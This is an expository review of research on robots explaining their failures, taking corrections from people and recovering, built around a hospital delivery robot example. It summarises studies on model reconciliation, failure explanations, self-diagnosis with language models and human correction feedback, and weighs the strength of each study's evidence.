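A nurse who hears why the robot chose corridor B may be able to correct the belief behind the choice. Such corrections can resolve many miscoordinations, which are breakdowns in joint work caused by partners' different beliefs about the goal, the plan or the situation.

### Correcting the robot's belief

Suppose the nurse has just moved the last bed out of corridor A when she sees the robot turn towards B. Recovery takes five steps:

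1. She notices that the robot is going the long way round and asks why.
2. The robot works out which belief is behind the disagreement. They agree on the length of both corridors, so it must be the chance of a blockage.
3. The robot states that belief: "I think there is a 40% chance that A is blocked."
4. She replies that she has just cleared A, and the robot lowers its estimate to 10%.
5. The robot replans. A now takes 60 + 0.1 × 120 = 72 seconds on average, 18 seconds less than B, so it switches to A.

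The robot can allow for the chance that she is wrong. If reports like hers are right 86% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate from 40% to about 10%. Even if they were right only 70% of the time, the estimate would fall below the 25% threshold and the robot would still switch. Her correction was about this morning, so tomorrow the robot should go back to its record of past trips.

The conversation has to be quick. If the robot waits at the junction, a discussion of more than 18 seconds uses up all the time that corridor A would save. If it is already in corridor B, it has to drive back first, so turning round saves time only during the first nine seconds.

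Robots are poor at the first step. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between people and robots, found that robots' policies often continue with the original plan after a person disrupts it, and sometimes get dangerously close to the person. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of medical robot failures, distinguishes faults inside a robot from failures that people experience even though hardware and software work correctly. The trip down B is a failure of the second kind, so the robot will not receive an error code.

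The robot might instead detect its mistake from the nurse's reaction. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes earlier research in which software detected technical failures from users' head and shoulder movements. It also cites work in which human observers spotted a robot's mistakes most reliably when the user looked confused. But the robot couldn't tell from a confused face which belief is wrong, so it would still have to ask.

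*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), by Besch, Mai and colleagues, describes a system for the later steps. It controls a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. The reason may be that the robot has no record of that kind of object, hasn't detected one in the room, hasn't learned the action, or has a record showing that a condition for the action isn't met. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed. The robot then changes its record and offers the action again.

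The original form of model reconciliation requires a model of the user's beliefs in advance, but this system uses the user's question to identify where those beliefs differ from its own model.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each, using a digital copy of the robot. It always gave the right explanation when the robot hadn't located an object. It was right 79% of the time about unmet conditions and 78% of the time when suggesting how to recover. Some errors came from the robot's name for a kitchen cabinet, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%, but the researchers measured this on the same situations that had revealed the problem. They haven't yet run a user study. The system also marks an unmet condition as met when the user says it is, so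 a mistaken user can give the robot false information.

### Explanations that help people fix a fault

Sometimes a robot is stuck and needs someone to help it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), Das, Banerjee and Chernova tested what it should tell a person without technical training. They simulated a robot that had to carry objects from a kitchen table to a counter but failed for one of six reasons. Seventy people recruited online first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed 12 more, with one of these kinds of explanation:

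| What the explanation contains | Hospital example |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | The robot stops |
| The failed action | "I couldn't pick up the box." |
| The failed action and its cause | "I couldn't pick up the box because it is too far away." |
| The last successful action and the failed one | "I found the box but couldn't pick it up." |
| All three | "I found the box but couldn't pick it up because it is too far away." |

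People improved significantly more at identifying what had gone wrong when the explanation included the cause than when it mentioned only actions (p = .014) or when they got no explanation (p = .001). People told the cause also improved more at choosing a remedy than people given no explanation (p = .007). Mentioning the last successful action also helped, compared with giving no explanation. The researchers recommend including the failed action, its cause and the last successful action, but they report no significant difference showing that this works better than giving only the failed action and its cause.

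The scores for identifying the cause partly measure reading comprehension, because the explanation had just stated the cause. The remedies are better evidence, because people had to work them out.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the explanations from the robot's internal data. On average, it was right about 82% of the time in an office where it hadn't trained. In a study with 41 people, its explanations helped them identify causes about as much as handwritten ones did. The improvement in choosing remedies over having no explanation fell just short of significance (p = .06). The researchers had trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the office scenes later shown to participants, so it might do worse in another building. Its mistakes could also waste a helper's time. For example, it sometimes gave an object being too far away as the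 cause of a controller fault, which moving the object wouldn't fix.

### Robots that explain failures to themselves

A robot can also use an explanation to plan its own correction. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns a robot's camera images, sounds and gripper readings into a written summary with three levels of detail. The most detailed level describes what the sensors registered at each moment. The next has captions for moments when something changed, and the shortest gives the situation at the end of each subgoal, such as picking up a pot.

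A language model, GPT-4, first checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If it finds one that failed, it reads the captions up to that point to look for the cause. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one example, a robot boiling water tried to put a pot on the stove at 44 seconds, but its gripper was empty. The caption at 36 seconds had recorded the sound of something dropping, so the language model could explain that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

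Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated failures. After execution failures, such as the dropped pot, the robot completed 79% of tasks when the planner received an explanation and 42% when it didn't. After planning mistakes, the figures were 81% and 56%. These percentages imply that explanations raised the number of repaired failures from 50 to 80. When a cup was blocking a coffee machine, for instance, the planner with an explanation moved the cup, while the one without repeated the original plan.

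This is strong evidence that explanations can help a robot recover, but it comes from favourable conditions. The simulator gave the software the identity and state of every object. The software correctly explained 88% of execution failures in simulation, but 69% of those in a set of 30 real failures, and the researchers report no corrections for the real failures. The method also assumes that nothing else in the room changes, which is rarely true in a hospital.

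A correct explanation didn't guarantee a successful repair. One version, which used only the subgoal summaries, explained 77% of execution failures correctly but repaired only 51%. Another, in which the language model wrote its own summary of everything, explained 56% correctly and repaired 65%. Human judges decided which explanations were correct and informative, and an explanation that satisfies them may not help a planner fix the failure.

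*FailSafe* (2025) points out that the current vision-language-action models used in newer robots can't directly use corrections written as complex instructions. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) therefore gives them visual corrections. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds recovery into the training demonstrations so that the robot learns to retry by itself, and uses a language model to analyse videos of failures afterwards. In *Recova* (2026), a software agent chooses a recovery, checks whether it worked, and asks a person for help if no recovery works. The person's demonstration then becomes training data.

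Developers also need better tests of recovery. The best models succeed at nearly 100% of the LIBERO household tasks, but *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) argues that this doesn't show they can recover from a failure. Its more than 2,000 scenarios test different kinds of recovery, from repeating an action to putting the surroundings back in order.

### When the cause isn't clear

A robot's own arms can also fail to coordinate. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) describes a simulated robot that turns a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. If the hands act at different times, the door stays shut even though each hand made the right movement. A sensor on the pushing hand can't detect that the other hand was late, so a robot relying on that sensor would wrongly conclude that it should push harder.

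The right repair depended on the cause. Correcting the timing fixed 127 of 133 failures in which only the timing was wrong, and pushing harder fixed 81 of 134 in which the only problem was a weak push. Another 119 failures had both problems. Making both corrections fixed 81 of these, while correcting only the timing fixed three and only pushing harder fixed none.

The robot's sensors often couldn't show whether a badly timed push had also been too weak. A policy that settled on a single cause repaired 211 of the 386 failures within two tries. Another policy checked only whether the hands had acted together, corrected either timing or force accordingly, and corrected both if the door stayed shut. It repaired 297, as many as a policy that was given the true cause. Having the true cause still helped on the first try, with 289 repairs against 200. A robot can therefore manage without a full diagnosis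 if a second attempt is safe, as it might be with a door but not with a glass vial.

Bonin and colleagues also showed a vision-language model two images of each attempt and asked whether a particular hand had been late. They scored how well its answers distinguished late hands from weak pushes; guessing would score 0.5. For the hand with the key, the score ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on how they worded the question, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal state scored 0.99. The internal state contained the information, but the answers didn't reliably reflect it, so a hospital shouldn't rely on such a model's diagnosis after trying only one wording of the question.

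### Explaining during teamwork

When people and robots work together, the timing of explanations matters as well as their content. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (2021), Chiou, Demir and colleagues had 60 people follow a robot through a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft and mark victims and damage on a map. A researcher secretly controlled the robot. It left its planned route when it met debris or a new opening, and it dealt with questions about this in one of four ways:

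- It explained without being asked.
- It explained only if asked.
- It explained only if asked, but participants had practised asking it questions first.
- It never explained.

These differences had no significant overall effect on how many victims people marked correctly (p = .73), the accuracy of their maps (p = .14) or their workload (p = .42). Maps were more accurate when the robot volunteered explanations than when people had practised asking for them (p = .02), but not significantly more accurate than when it gave none.

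Chiou and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of explanations, combined with updates the robot gives without being asked, works best. They base this partly on a statistical model of which teams did well, which can't show that the explanations caused the success. In that model, they counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations and treated explanations the robot gave without being asked as ordinary updates.

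Explanations may have made little difference because participants could watch the robot's camera feed and often see the debris for themselves, which a nurse waiting on the ward cannot do.

The study gives better evidence about how people ask questions. In early trials, most participants didn't ask for information, so the researchers added the practice. It led to more questions about the robot's status and location, but not to more "why" questions. Asking also takes more effort than receiving a volunteered explanation. A person has to work out what they need to know, phrase the question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in, whereas a volunteered explanation requires only the last two steps. If the hospital robot explains itself only when asked, some nurses may never hear about the 40%.

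Explanations can also improve someone's understanding without improving their work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used a Minecraft task in which a person builds a house while a software teammate collects materials. In their first experiment, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each: one with no explanation, one with a short phrase about what the teammate was doing, and one with a diagram of the rules it used to choose its actions. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask questions. Explanations helped people answer the harder questions, about how the teammate made decisions and what it would do next, but didn't help them notice what was happening, which they could already see.

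In a second experiment, people played alongside the teammate. Novices did better with explanations, although more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. All these effects were statistically significant. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from the information. The diagrams showed the rules that the teammate actually followed, so even an accurate explanation can distract someone who is busy and already knows what to do.

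### Learning about the robot after the task

A team can avoid this distraction by saving some explanations for later. Military units and emergency services hold after-action reviews, in which they go over what they planned, what happened and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for doing this with an AI teammate. The tool replays the mission from the person's and the AI's views side by side, while a language model answers questions.

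In the paper's example, the AI keeps chopping wood when its human partner already has enough to build the whole house. The person can ask which part of its decision process the AI was in. To answer accurately, the language model needs a document describing how the AI makes decisions. In a hospital, the model would also need the robot's decision-rationale log. Without the log, it could only explain how the robot usually chooses a corridor. A nurse reviewing a week of trips might discover that the robot never learns a corridor has been cleared unless someone tells it, and start telling it before it sets off.

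People may also judge explanations more easily once they know the task. Packy (2025) investigated this in three studies for a University of Maryland dissertation, *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*. Participants assessed computer-generated explanations of varying correctness before and after learning to carry out a sequence of steps. They worked alone in the first study and with a humanoid robot in the other two, which also measured trust, workload and electrical activity in the brain.

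Packy concludes that learning gave people an internal model of the sequence, which would make it easier to judge how good an explanation was. This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations slowed experts down, but both could be true. An experienced nurse might quickly recognise a bad explanation and still prefer not to listen to explanations during a busy shift. She would be a good person to review the robot's explanations afterwards.

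### What robots can learn from corrections

A robot can also learn from people if it interprets their corrections properly. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could grab and redirect the arm at any time. They thought the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. Without intervention, it would have succeeded in 75% of placements for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

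The researchers found no evidence that legible motion helped people make corrections sooner or judge better when to make them, although they had expected both. The robot's competence made more of a difference. When the motion was legible, people corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8. The difference was similar with predictable motion. The researchers had expected people to give the competent robot more time. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The researchers analyzed about 1,950 corrections as if they were independent, although they came from only 60 people, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

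The results on whether people made the right corrections are harder to interpret, because the figures contradict each other:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coming failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of uncorrected placements that were failures, as reported | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 1% | 26% |

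Each person saw 64 placements. The incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of them, so if people missed 11.3%, they left about five failures uncorrected. They also left nearly all of its 16 successes alone. About five of the 21 uncorrected placements, or 24%, should then have been failures, far more than 4.1%. The figures would roughly agree if the labels for the two robots had been swapped. In that case, people overlooked more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers had originally predicted, and the paper's conclusion on this point would be reversed.

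With either set of labels, some uncorrected placements were failures, so a robot that treats silence as approval will learn some mistakes. A nurse who lets the hospital robot go down corridor B may agree with its choice or may not have been looking.

People who used more force tended to make more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak, and it was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. The researchers advise learning mainly from the correction and giving less weight to how an incompetent robot was moving beforehand, because people often let it go wrong for a while before they intervene.

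### When an explanation is worth the interruption

The hospital robot shouldn't explain every problem. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and then chose between betting $2 on the robot or on a coin. A success right after a failure had the same effect on the robot's perceived reliability as a success with no failure before it, even though the robot didn't try to repair trust. If the robot drops a box and picks it up again undamaged, it can probably carry on without explaining and leave the details in its log.

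A robot should interrupt someone when that person can provide information or help it needs, such as confirming that a location is clear or moving a box it can't reach. General explanations of how the robot works can usually wait for a review.

This advice may change as a team gains experience together, and none of these results shows what happens over weeks. The search-and-rescue participants spent about an hour and a half in the study, and Paleja and colleagues chose to study teammates who were new to each other. *RFM-HRI* draws on three years of field studies in emergency rooms, but it uses them to identify kinds of robot error, not to test whether explanations help. After a month, nurses might need fewer explanations, or they might tire of correcting the robot and stop telling it when A is clear. To find out, a hospital would have to follow the same staff and robot for several weeks and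 record how often the staff correct the robot, how often they are right, and whether the same misunderstandings recur.
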